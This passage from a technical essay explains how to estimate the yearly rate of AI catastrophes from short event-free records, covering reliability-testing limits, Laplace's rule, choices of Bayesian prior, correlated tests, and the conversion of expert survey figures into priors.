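Faster testing can also shorten the wait in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. AI developers can also run evaluations faster than real use, but this only helps with failures that a test can reproduce. A catastrophe that depended on how thousands of companies and governments reacted would be hard to reproduce in a test.

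Testers can try to save time by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system and found diminishing returns. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the ones that take longest to find. For one program, Butler and Finelli extended the trend from the first six repairs and found that the program would need 23 repairs in all to reach the aviation target. Finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't simply add the event-free time before a repair to the time after it.

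Another shortcut is to test the parts separately and multiply their failure rates. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority, it would fail about three times in a trillion runs, provided the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

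A long event-free record can easily hide this dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but they actually do so once in ten million. A century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

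AI evaluators multiply probabilities in a similar way when they split a dangerous task, such as an AI agent setting up its own infrastructure, into milestones and test each from a prepared starting point. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails every test. Suppose it fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want to show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. Under the paper's main method, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts in deployment if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

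The result from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also depends on the agent never having a better chance at a milestone in deployment than it had in the test, whatever has happened before. They show why an average is not enough. If an agent has a 10% chance of being in a state where every attempt succeeds, and otherwise always fails, its average chance at each of two milestones is 10%. Multiplying these gives 1%, but its real chance of passing both is 10%. They acknowledge that the tests cannot check this assumption.

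Some products are very reliable, and long use can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that people cannot know a new system is this reliable until it has been used a great deal. They think combining tests with other evidence, such as mathematical proofs or the developer's past record, helps only a little, because that evidence is usually weak too. They would rather design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on one program. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

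*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returns to the subject and accepts that cheaper computers have made far longer simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubts become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer. The paper also denies that the earlier work set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can afford to collect.

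### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Analysts who want a single forecast rather than a bound often use *Laplace's rule of succession*. After S events in n trials, the rule gives the chance of an event in the next trial as (S + 1)/(n + 2), which is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. With no events, this is 1/(n + 2). Norton recounts that Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, counting each day in five thousand years of recorded history as a trial.

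The rule makes most sense when the trials come in natural units. Littlewood and Strigini apply it to a software development method that has always succeeded so far. If all ten products developed with the method met their targets, the next has an 11/12 chance of doing so. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too high for anybody who needs near certainty.

Calendar time has no natural unit, and the answer depends on which unit the analyst picks, as in the earthquake example earlier. Suppose three years have passed without an AI catastrophe, and the analyst wants the chance of at least one in the next three. If the analyst divides each three-year period into N trials, the prior chance of no event in the first period is 1/(N + 1). Given no event in the first period, the chance of none in the second is (N + 1)/(2N + 1).

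| Length of one trial | Trials in three years | Chance of no event in the first three years, before any data | Chance of an event in the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| One year | 3 | 25% | 43% |
| One month | 36 | 2.7% | 49% |
| One day | 1,095 | 0.09% | 50% |

The rows differ only in their priors. With daily trials, a uniform prior gives a 50% chance of an event on the first day, so the analyst starts out almost certain that at least one event will occur in the three years. A uniform prior on the yearly chance covers rates from zero to one expected event a year, while a uniform prior on the daily chance covers rates up to 365 a year. As the trials get shorter, the prior approaches a flat prior over all rates.

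Sevilla and Erdil propose a *time-invariant* version that removes the choice. They let the number of slices grow without limit, and the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, settles at

1/(1 + t/T)

This equals T/(T + t), which Littlewood and Strigini derived from a flat prior in 1993. For a record of S events in a fixed period T, Sevilla and Erdil raise this ratio to the power S + 1. They use the power S instead if the analyst started the period at the first recorded event, because such a record was bound to contain that event.

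They also tried a prior proportional to 1/λ, which stays the same when the analyst switches from years to days. With no events, it gives a 100% chance that the event will never happen, a result they call absurd. Littlewood and Strigini had encountered the same problem, and Sevilla and Erdil avoid it by adding one imaginary event to the record.

The time-invariant rule gives consistent answers, but not necessarily sensible ones. After three quiet years, it gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next year and 50% in the next three. These figures are high because the rule adds an imaginary event to the record, and one event in three years is a high rate. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and they advise against using it to forecast a period much longer than the record. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*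 similarly argues that the original rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it assigns a 50% chance to an event in the first trial.

That article's remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first trial, based on similar cases or common sense. With a first-year chance of 1% and still one imaginary event, the resulting prior is nearly the same as the earlier gamma prior with a = 1. After three event-free years, the next year's chance is just under 1%, compared with 25% under the time-invariant rule.

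## How strongly the choice of prior drives the answer

After the same three quiet years, the estimated chance of catastrophe next year can be 1% or 25%, depending entirely on the prior. Some analysts try to avoid choosing a prior by using a *default prior*, a standard curve that statisticians designed to add as little as possible to the data. They still have to choose among several defaults, which disagree most before any catastrophe has happened.

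### Default priors on a short record

The *flat prior* gives every rate the same weight. This is less neutral than it sounds, because it puts as much weight on rates between 10 and 11 catastrophes a year as on rates between 0 and 1.

Estimates of low rates have smaller errors than estimates of high ones, and the Jeffreys prior accounts for this. An estimate of λ from exposure T has a standard deviation of √(λ/T), which grows with λ, but the error in √λ is about the same at every rate. The Jeffreys prior is therefore flat in √λ, which gives λ a density proportional to 1/√λ.

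The 1/λ prior is flat in the logarithm of λ, so rates between 0.001 and 0.01 get as much weight as rates between 0.01 and 0.1. This prior seems to suit someone who doesn't even know λ's order of magnitude.

The flat, Jeffreys and 1/λ priors are all gamma priors with rate b = 0, and their shapes a are 1, 1/2 and 0, respectively. After k events in exposure T, the posterior is gamma(a + k, T).

| Prior | Mean, no events | 95% upper bound, no events | Mean, one event | 95% upper bound, one event |
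|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1/T | 3.0/T | 2/T | 4.7/T |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/T | 1.9/T | 1.5/T | 3.9/T |
| 1/λ | none | none | 1/T | 3.0/T |

With T = 3 years and no AI catastrophe, the flat prior gives a mean rate of 0.33 catastrophes a year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.17. If one catastrophe had happened, the means would be 0.67 a year for the flat prior, 0.50 for Jeffreys and 0.33 for the 1/λ prior.

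After three years without a catastrophe, a flat prior gives a mean estimate of a third of a catastrophe a year. That figure comes from the one imaginary event the flat prior adds, so it is not a neutral reading of the record. The mean falls to 1% a year only after a hundred event-free years, or fifty under the Jeffreys prior.

With a flat prior, the estimate also depends heavily on when the analyst starts counting. Counting ten event-free years of AI instead of three lowers it from 33% a year to 10%. With a gamma(1, 100) prior, the same change lowers it only from 0.97% to 0.91%.

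After any event-free period, however long, the flat prior's mean is twice the Jeffreys mean. That ratio falls only when events occur. After ten events the means are 11/T and 10.5/T, so the choice between the two defaults hardly matters.

Littlewood and Strigini found that the 1/λ prior gives no usable posterior without an event, because we cannot tell whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion from a record with no events. In *Non informative Priors*, Zio (2026) gives the corresponding condition for test runs, which is at least one failure and at least one success.

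Cutting the prior off at both ends makes it usable, but the answer then depends heavily on where the cut-offs are. Suppose the upper limit is one event a year and three years pass without an event. The mean rate is then 6.0% a year with a lower limit of one in a thousand a year, 2.6% with one in a million, and 1.7% with one in a billion. I doubt anyone could justify choosing one of these lower limits over the others.

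### Candid or conservative

Some analysts use a default prior even though they accept that its estimate is too high, because a high estimate of a danger feels safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues against this habit.

One of their examples is a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The symmetrical beta priors that statisticians use as defaults give upper bounds anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. These priors also put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which no radiologist would believe.

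An honest radiologist would base their prior on the old agent's risk. Suppose they expect the new agent to have the same risk, 0.15%, and are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. The beta prior that fits these beliefs has only as much weight as data from 28 patients. Updating it on the 167 patients lowers the expected risk to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%. Winkler and his colleagues then kept the prior mean at 0.15% and varied the prior's weight from one patient to 5,000. The bound varied considerably but never rose above 0.4%.

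Their other example shows how a "conservative" estimate can make a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a trial of a blood test for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false positives. If it never did, she was certainly ill. The rule of three allows a false-positive rate of up to 3/13,000, and at that rate her chance of having the disorder, which affects one baby in 250,000, was below 2%. A prior based on what medical experts knew about the test gave an expected false-positive rate of 1/14,000 and a 5.3% chance that she was ill.

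An inflated estimate of the AI catastrophe rate could mislead people in a similar way. Suppose a government passes a safety law and three years follow without a catastrophe. If the analyst had put the earlier rate at a third of a catastrophe a year, the chance of three such years without the law was only 37%, so the law appears to have helped. If the analyst had put it at 1% a year, the chance was 97%, so the three years are almost no evidence about the law's effect.

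Browne and Eddings, in *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply*, objected on behalf of people who do not want to choose a prior. Browne thought such people needed a more accurate shortcut than the rule of three, which overstates the exact bound by 7.8% at 20 trials. He proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound when n is at least 3. The reply was that a more accurate shortcut has the same faults as the old one, and that the prior matters even more with very few trials, so the analyst has "an obligation" to think about it.

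Eddings made a deeper objection, that a probability distribution is a dubious way to represent ignorance. He preferred to report the likelihood, along with every value that makes the data at least 1/k times as probable as the best-fitting value does, where k is usually 8 or 32. For three years without an AI catastrophe, the range runs from 0 to 0.69 a year with k = 8, or to 1.16 with k = 32. An advantage of this method is that it shows how little the record helps to tell rates apart. Three quiet years are only 3% more probable at a rate of 0.01% a year than at a rate of 1%.

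In reply, Winkler agreed that experimenters should publish the likelihood, but pointed out that people usually have to make a decision, which requires a posterior. Eddings had accepted that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler wanted experimenters to commit to a prior, report the result, and show how it changes under reasonable alternatives. That seems right for AI catastrophes, where an insurer cannot set a premium from a likelihood alone, but reasonable priors can be very far apart.

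### Fixing the mean and leaving the rest open

An analyst may be able to defend a mean for the prior but have no view on its shape. For this case, *Constrained noninformative priors in risk assessment* (Atwood, 1996) proposes a compromise in which the analyst fixes the mean and then chooses the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, meaning the one that is as spread out as that mean allows. Atwood measures spread on the scale where the data are about equally precise everywhere, which for a Poisson rate λ is √λ.

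The result is a familiar curve. On the √λ scale, the most spread-out distribution with a fixed mean for λ has a density proportional to exp(−bλ). Converting from √λ back to λ multiplies this by 1/√λ, which gives

λ^(−1/2) × exp(−bλ)

This is a gamma prior with a = 1/2 and b = 1/(2 × mean). For a mean of 1% a year, b is 50 years, which gives the a = 0.5 prior from the earlier comparison of four people. After one catastrophe in three years, its estimate is 2.8% a year. The plain Jeffreys prior, which has the same shape but no fixed mean, gives 50%.

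Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants often use Atwood's prior, which is a sensible choice when only a mean is given. But its shape parameter of 1/2 comes from a mathematical convention rather than from anything known about AI. With a mean of 1%, the prior gives a 95% probability that the rate lies between 0.001% and 5% a year, and only a 0.16% chance that it exceeds 10%. It therefore does not represent the beliefs of someone who seriously fears that AI is very dangerous.

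### A prior with two worlds

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a dangerous world, where the catastrophe rate is 0.1 a year, and a 90% chance to a safe one, where it is 0.0001. Their mean estimate of the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 1% a year.

Three years without a catastrophe have a 74% chance in the dangerous world and a 99.97% chance in the safe one. Observing them lowers the probability of the dangerous world from 10% to 7.6% and the mean rate to about 0.8%. Exactly one catastrophe in three years has a 22% chance in the dangerous world and a 0.03% chance in the safe one. Observing that instead raises the probability of the dangerous world from 10% to 98.8% and the mean rate to 9.9%. With a gamma prior that has a = 1 and a mean of 1%, the same catastrophe would raise the mean rate only to 1.9%.

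The table adds a gamma prior with the same mean and standard deviation as the two-world prior, which requires a = 0.113 and b = 11.2 years.

| Prior, all with a mean of about 1% | Three quiet years | Fifty quiet years | One event in three years | Two events in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worlds | 0.77% | 0.018% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Gamma, same standard deviation | 0.80% | 0.19% | 7.8% | 14.8% |
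| Gamma, a = 0.5 (Atwood) | 0.94% | 0.50% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Gamma, a = 1 | 0.97% | 0.67% | 1.9% | 2.9% |

The top two rows nearly agree after three quiet years but differ by a factor of ten after fifty. By then, someone who considers only two worlds has almost ruled out the dangerous one and estimates a rate of about 0.01% a year. The gamma prior also includes rates in between, such as 1% a year, which fifty quiet years do little to rule out. An analyst who asked only for a prior's mean and standard deviation would miss this difference.

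The two-world prior also gives odd results after a second catastrophe. After the first, the person is almost sure they live in the dangerous world, and their estimate cannot go above 10% a year because they never considered a higher rate, though real people would surely reconsider. A prior with two rates is best for showing how a disagreement about the nature of AI leads to different estimates, but it becomes misleading once the data fit neither rate well.

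If the first catastrophe came after fifty quiet years, the two-world estimate would rise from 0.018% to 4.3%, a factor of about 245. A long quiet period can therefore make someone who uses this estimate very confident, even though a single catastrophe would change it drastically.

### The worst prior an assessor cannot rule out

All these priors are far more detailed than most people's beliefs. Someone may be able to defend a 50% chance that the rate is very low but have no idea how the other 50% is spread over higher rates. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the beliefs the assessor can defend, and finds the prior consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic answer. According to Salako and Zhao (2022), who review the method's later uses in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for safety-critical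 software.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) don't simply use a beta or gamma prior because, when there are no failures, a family of curves chosen for convenience can determine the result. This matters little when there are many failures, since the data then dominate. They add that the available record nearly always contains no failures, because engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old record obsolete.

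In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence θ that λ is at most ε, a very low rate, and wants to claim that λ is at most b, a higher but still tolerable rate. As before, an event-free period T multiplies the weight of each rate by exp(−λT). The assessor's confidence in the claim is then the weight at or below b divided by the total weight.

A pessimist who wanted to make this confidence as small as possible would reason as follows. The probability θ has to go somewhere between 0 and ε. It supports the claim wherever it goes, but it supports it least at ε, where a quiet record is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ should go above b, where it counts against the claim. It does the most damage just above b, because higher rates make a quiet record harder to explain. The worst-case confidence is therefore

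θ × exp(−εT) / [θ × exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) × exp(−bT)]

Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that the AI catastrophe rate is at most 0.0001 a year and wants to claim that it is at most 0.01. Before any data, the worst-case confidence in that claim is 50%. Three years without a catastrophe raise it to 50.7%, and a hundred raise it to 73%. Reaching 95% would take about 297 years, close to the 300 that the rule of three requires.

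A stronger starting belief shortens the wait to reach 95% confidence, but it does not make three quiet years more informative. An assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.0001 per year moves to 90.3% after three quiet years and needs about 75 to reach 95%. The person with two worlds also starts at 90%, but reaches 92.4% after three years and 99.9% after fifty, because they put all their remaining probability on a rate of 0.1, which quiet years soon make implausible. The pessimist reaches only 93.7% after fifty years, because they put the remaining probability just above 0.01, a rate at which fifty quiet years still have a 61% chance.

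An insurer would want the worst-case mean rather than confidence in a bound. Zhao and his colleagues derived a limit on this for an assessor who has confidence θ that a catastrophic failure is impossible. For a yearly rate, their argument places the remaining probability on a single rate q, whose contribution to the mean is proportional to q × exp(−qT). This is largest when q = 1/T, so the mean cannot exceed

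[(1 − θ)/θ] × 1/(2.718 × T)

Someone who is 90% sure that AI cannot cause a catastrophe would thus have a mean estimate of at most 1.4% a year after three quiet years. If they were 50% sure, the limit would be 12%.

In a simulation with an underwater robot, Zhao and colleagues set the true chance of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 each time the robot was in an unsafe state. Their method started from 90% confidence that such a failure was impossible, and after 49 missions it estimated the chance at 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value. That error is modest for a method that otherwise assumes little, but 90% confidence in impossibility is a strong starting assumption.

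### When more clean tests lower confidence

The worst case above still assumes that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this. Its model has two unknowns, the chance that a test fails and the chance that a test fails if the previous one did. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes.

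In the extreme case, every test gives the same result. A system with a 1% chance of failure then has a 99% chance of passing one test and the same chance of passing a million. A tester learns no more from a million passes than from one. This could happen because the tests are all unrepresentatively easy, or because whatever checks the answers misses mistakes.

Salako and Zhao compared three assessors who all expected a failure chance of one in 10,000 but were 60%, 63% and 83% sure that the system's true chance was no higher than that. Each allowed a 5% chance that test results were positively correlated and a 5% chance that they were negatively correlated. When the assessors ignored these doubts, their confidence rose towards certainty as clean tests accumulated. When they included the doubts, their worst-case confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. Only the positive correlation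 mattered, because a system whose failures alternate with successes would soon have failed.

For example, a tester might be 50% sure that an AI model fails in at most 0.01% of runs, want to claim that it fails in at most 1%, and allow a 5% chance that the runs are positively correlated. By the reasoning above, the worst-case confidence in that claim is 70% after 100 clean runs, peaks at about 90% after 700, then falls to 79% after 10,000 and 6% after 50,000. It falls because even a model that fails in 0.01% of independent runs has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 in a row. A worse model whose runs all pass or all fail together has a 99% chance, so it becomes the better explanation for the clean record.

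An implausibly clean record is a reason for testers to check the tests, not to stop early to protect their confidence. Salako and Zhao say the assessor then has to rule out problems that could be mistaken for good performance.

The fall does not occur if the assessor assigns some probability to the system having no faults, because a perfect system passes every test, but worst-case confidence still has a ceiling. In Salako and Zhao's example of a nuclear protection system, the assessor is 70% sure that the software has no faults. If the assessor also allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, worst-case confidence can never rise above 93%, because no number of clean tests can distinguish a perfect system from a flawed one whose test results are always the same.

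They also found that a few failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none would. They applied the model to driverless cars, with a target of one fatal event per hundred million miles. An isolated failure between long successful stretches shows that results do not depend strongly on one another, which makes the successes stronger evidence. Each failure still greatly increases the distance the cars have to drive, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

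A 5% doubt about independence makes almost no difference for the yearly record of AI catastrophes. If each year is treated as a test, this doubt lowers the worst-case confidence after three years without a catastrophe by about 0.05 percentage points. Correlation becomes important in long series of tests, such as evaluation runs.

### No single prior is always the cautious one

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that no single prior is the most pessimistic in every case, because a prior is cautious only relative to a particular claim, record and set of defensible beliefs. If the claim is that the failure probability is below some bound, the most pessimistic prior places probability just above that bound. If the claim is that software will handle its next m demands without failing, the prior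 places that probability elsewhere, at a point that changes with m.

Salako and Muhammad solved this second problem for any number of past failures and compared the answer with the uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the amount of probability that prior puts in each of three ranges, and took the worst prior that matched those amounts. The number of clean demands needed rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the line between the upper two ranges. Most of the confidence that the 4,602 demands seemed to justify had come from the exact shape of the uniform prior inside those ranges.

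After one failure, the total rises to 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 in the worst case. These totals count the failure even if engineers have since fixed its cause. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 finding by Littlewood and Wright that this is more cautious than restarting the count after the repair. The same issue would arise after an AI catastrophe, when the developer would presumably announce a fix and ask others to judge the new system on its own record.

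Worst-case confidence can also collapse after a single catastrophe. The assessor who was 50% sure that the catastrophe rate was at most 0.0001 a year did not rule out a rate of exactly zero, so the pessimist can put the whole 50% there. One catastrophe then proves that the rate is not zero, and the worst-case confidence that it is at most 0.01 a year falls to zero. Adding a minimum rate of 0.00001 a year barely helps, since the confidence after one catastrophe in three years is then about 0.008%.

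Salako and Muhammad find a similar collapse in their own problem and reject the complaint that it is too pessimistic. They think it correctly shows which unfavourable conclusions the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to rule out. They accept, though, that claims of extremely high reliability will need starting beliefs strong enough to heavily influence the result. The method makes those beliefs explicit, but someone still has to justify them.

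### Reporting a range

Conservative Bayesian inference gives only the most pessimistic estimate an assessor might reach. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, developed a version that also gives the most optimistic one. They designed it for what they call singular events, such as a catastrophic failure that would happen at most once before engineers changed the system. The assessor divides the possible rates into ranges and gives each a probability. The method then finds the lowest and highest posterior means that any prior with those probabilities could produce after an event-free period.

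Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that the AI catastrophe rate is at most 0.0001 a year, a 40% chance that it is between 0.0001 and 0.01, and a 10% chance that it is between 0.01 and 1.

| Record | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.10% a year | 10.4% a year |
| Three event-free years | 0.10% a year | 1.8% a year |
| A hundred event-free years | 0.004% a year | 0.28% a year |

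Here, three years without a catastrophe cut the highest possible mean by a factor of six. Before the data, the top 10% of the probability could all have sat at one catastrophe a year, which supplied nearly all of the 10.4%. A rate that high has only a 5% chance of producing three quiet years, so the mean is now highest when that probability sits at about 0.35 a year. The lowest possible mean hardly changes. A short record is therefore useful evidence against the most extreme rates, but it barely helps in choosing between moderate ones.

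For events that happen regularly, Zhao and colleagues instead use a set of gamma priors, with ranges for the mean and b. This would suit a panel whose members disagree. If their means run from 0.1% to 1% a year, and their values of b from 10 to 100 years, three years without a catastrophe give posterior means from 0.08% to 0.97%. With one catastrophe in three years, the posterior means run from 1.1% to 8.5%.

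The range is much wider after the catastrophe because the observed rate is far outside what the panel expected, and panel members differ in how readily they would abandon their earlier views. Zhao and his colleagues regard this widening as useful because it shows the user that the data and the prior conflict. A single gamma prior would have given one figure from the same record, without showing that equally defensible priors gave very different ones.

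## Expert surveys and historical base rates as priors

The beliefs behind a prior for AI catastrophes usually come from surveys of experts or from the history of other disasters. Experts give answers like "10% by 2100", and historians count events per century, so the analyst has to convert these into values of a and b.

### Turning "10% by 2100" into a gamma prior

In spring 2026, one research group asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert's answer was 10% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. With about 74 years to go and a constant rate λ, this means

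1 − exp(−74λ) = 0.10

λ = −ln(0.9)/74 = 0.0014

or about 0.14% a year.

A constant rate assumes that AI will be as dangerous in 2027 as in 2090, which the same experts don't seem to believe. Their median answers were 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, while a constant 0.14% a year gives 0.6% and 3.4%. Their figures imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards.

The danger could also be concentrated in a few months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI overtakes human scientists. In one illustrative scenario, the total chance of catastrophe is 75%, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The first fifteen months then carry a 29% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69% under a constant rate with the same total. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would therefore be far too reassured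 by fifteen months without a catastrophe.

The gamma distribution's shape parameter, a, reflects how uncertain the expert is. The analyst asks the expert for a low rate that the true rate has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high rate that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The ratio between these two rates depends only on a, so the analyst can calculate a from it.

To find b, the analyst needs the predictive formula, because an expert who says 10% has already averaged over their uncertainty about λ. Solving (b/(b + 74))ᵃ = 0.9 gives

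b = 74q/(1 − q), where q = 0.9^(1/a)

| High rate ÷ low rate | Shape a | b (years) | Mean rate | One event multiplies the mean by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.5 | 315 | 0.16% a year | 3 |
| 58 | 1 | 666 | 0.15% a year | 2 |
| 13 | 2 | 1,368 | 0.15% a year | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 6,987 | 0.14% a year | 1.1 |

The last column leaves out exposure, which hardly matters here. If one catastrophe happened in the next three years, the mean would rise to 0.47% a year with a = 0.5, but only to 0.16% with a = 10.

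If experts give their range as probabilities, the analyst should convert both ends to rates before taking their ratio. Suppose an expert says 10% by 2100, with a range from 0.6% to 28%. The ends correspond to 0.008% and 0.44% a year, a ratio of about 55, so a is close to 1.

The answers often do not fit together so well. A range from 1% to 45% also gives a ratio close to 58, but a gamma prior with a = 1 fitted to that range implies a 16% or 17% chance by 2100 instead of 10%. The analyst can ask the expert to reconsider, or can accept a worse fit at one end of the range. It makes sense to fit the high end more closely, since high rates contribute most of the mean.

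Very small values of a are hard to derive from a range with a low and a high rate. With the a = 0.1 used in earlier examples, the high rate is about ten trillion times the low one, and nobody has a view about rates that tiny. It is better to justify such a prior by asking directly how likely the rate is to be very high.

The wording of the question matters too. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the most likely value and a confidence interval. In a gamma distribution, the most likely value is (a − 1)/b if a is above 1, which is only half the mean when a = 2. If a is 1 or less, the most likely value is zero, even if the mean is high. An analyst who mistook the most likely value for the mean would underestimate the risk.

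### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results, released in September 2026, are based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

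On average, respondents gave an 18.3% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or lower and another quarter at 25% or higher, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on that survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's phrasing.

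The main AI Impacts question has no end date, which makes the answers awkward to use as priors because the yearly rate depends on the period the analyst assumes. A 10% chance is 0.14% a year if it covers the period to 2100, but 0.35% a year if it covers thirty years. Most respondents probably have roughly a century in mind, since specifying 100 years makes little difference to the mean answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% from a 2023 survey that specified 100 years, and the mean for the undated question that year was 16.2%.

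The question also covers only extinction or comparable outcomes, so the answers cannot serve directly as a prior for the rate of smaller catastrophes, which could be much higher.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) put the panel at 339 experts.

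The death threshold is almost the same as in California's SB 53, but the damage threshold is a hundred times higher. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and less often transport accidents. Some of these events might not meet the law's other conditions.

A 62% probability by the end of 2050 corresponds to a constant known rate of 3.9% a year. But when the probability is this high, uncertainty about the rate raises the mean considerably. With a = 1, the predictive formula gives b = 15 years and a mean of 6.7% a year, and with a = 0.5 the mean is 12% a year. Low rates contribute so little to the overall probability that an expert who is unsure of the rate has to allow for some very high rates to reach 62%. The mean would also fall quickly if no such event occurred. With a = 1, three years without one would lower it from 6.7% to 5.6%.

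In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters' estimates of existential risk were roughly an order of magnitude lower than experts', as Kauk notes. The two groups' close agreement in 2026 concerns a much smaller disaster, so it doesn't show that they now agree about extinction.

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus give lower figures than the AI researchers. As of March 2026, they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

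Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researchers Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

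The table converts these figures to constant yearly rates, treating undated answers as running to 2100.

| Forecaster | Event caused by AI | Stated chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| Same, general public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 35% by 2050 | 1.8% |
| Same, median expert, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
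| Same, median expert, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| AI Impacts, upper quartile | Extinction or disempowerment | 25%, undated | 0.39% |
| AI Impacts, lower quartile | Extinction or disempowerment | 1%, undated | 0.014% |
| Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Williams | Extinction | 70% in three years, conditional | 40% |
| Yampolskiy | "Doom" | 99.9%, undated | 9.3% |
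| Hubinger | Extinction | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% |
| LeCun | "Doom" | Below 0.01%, undated | Below 0.00014% |

The individual estimates span more than five orders of magnitude. Even within the middle half of AI Impacts respondents, estimates differ by a factor of almost 30. Some of the spread among individuals arises because their estimates cover different time periods and assume different conditions. Hubinger and the median AI Impacts respondent both said roughly 10%, but Hubinger's yearly rate is at least seven times as high because his estimate covers only the next decade.

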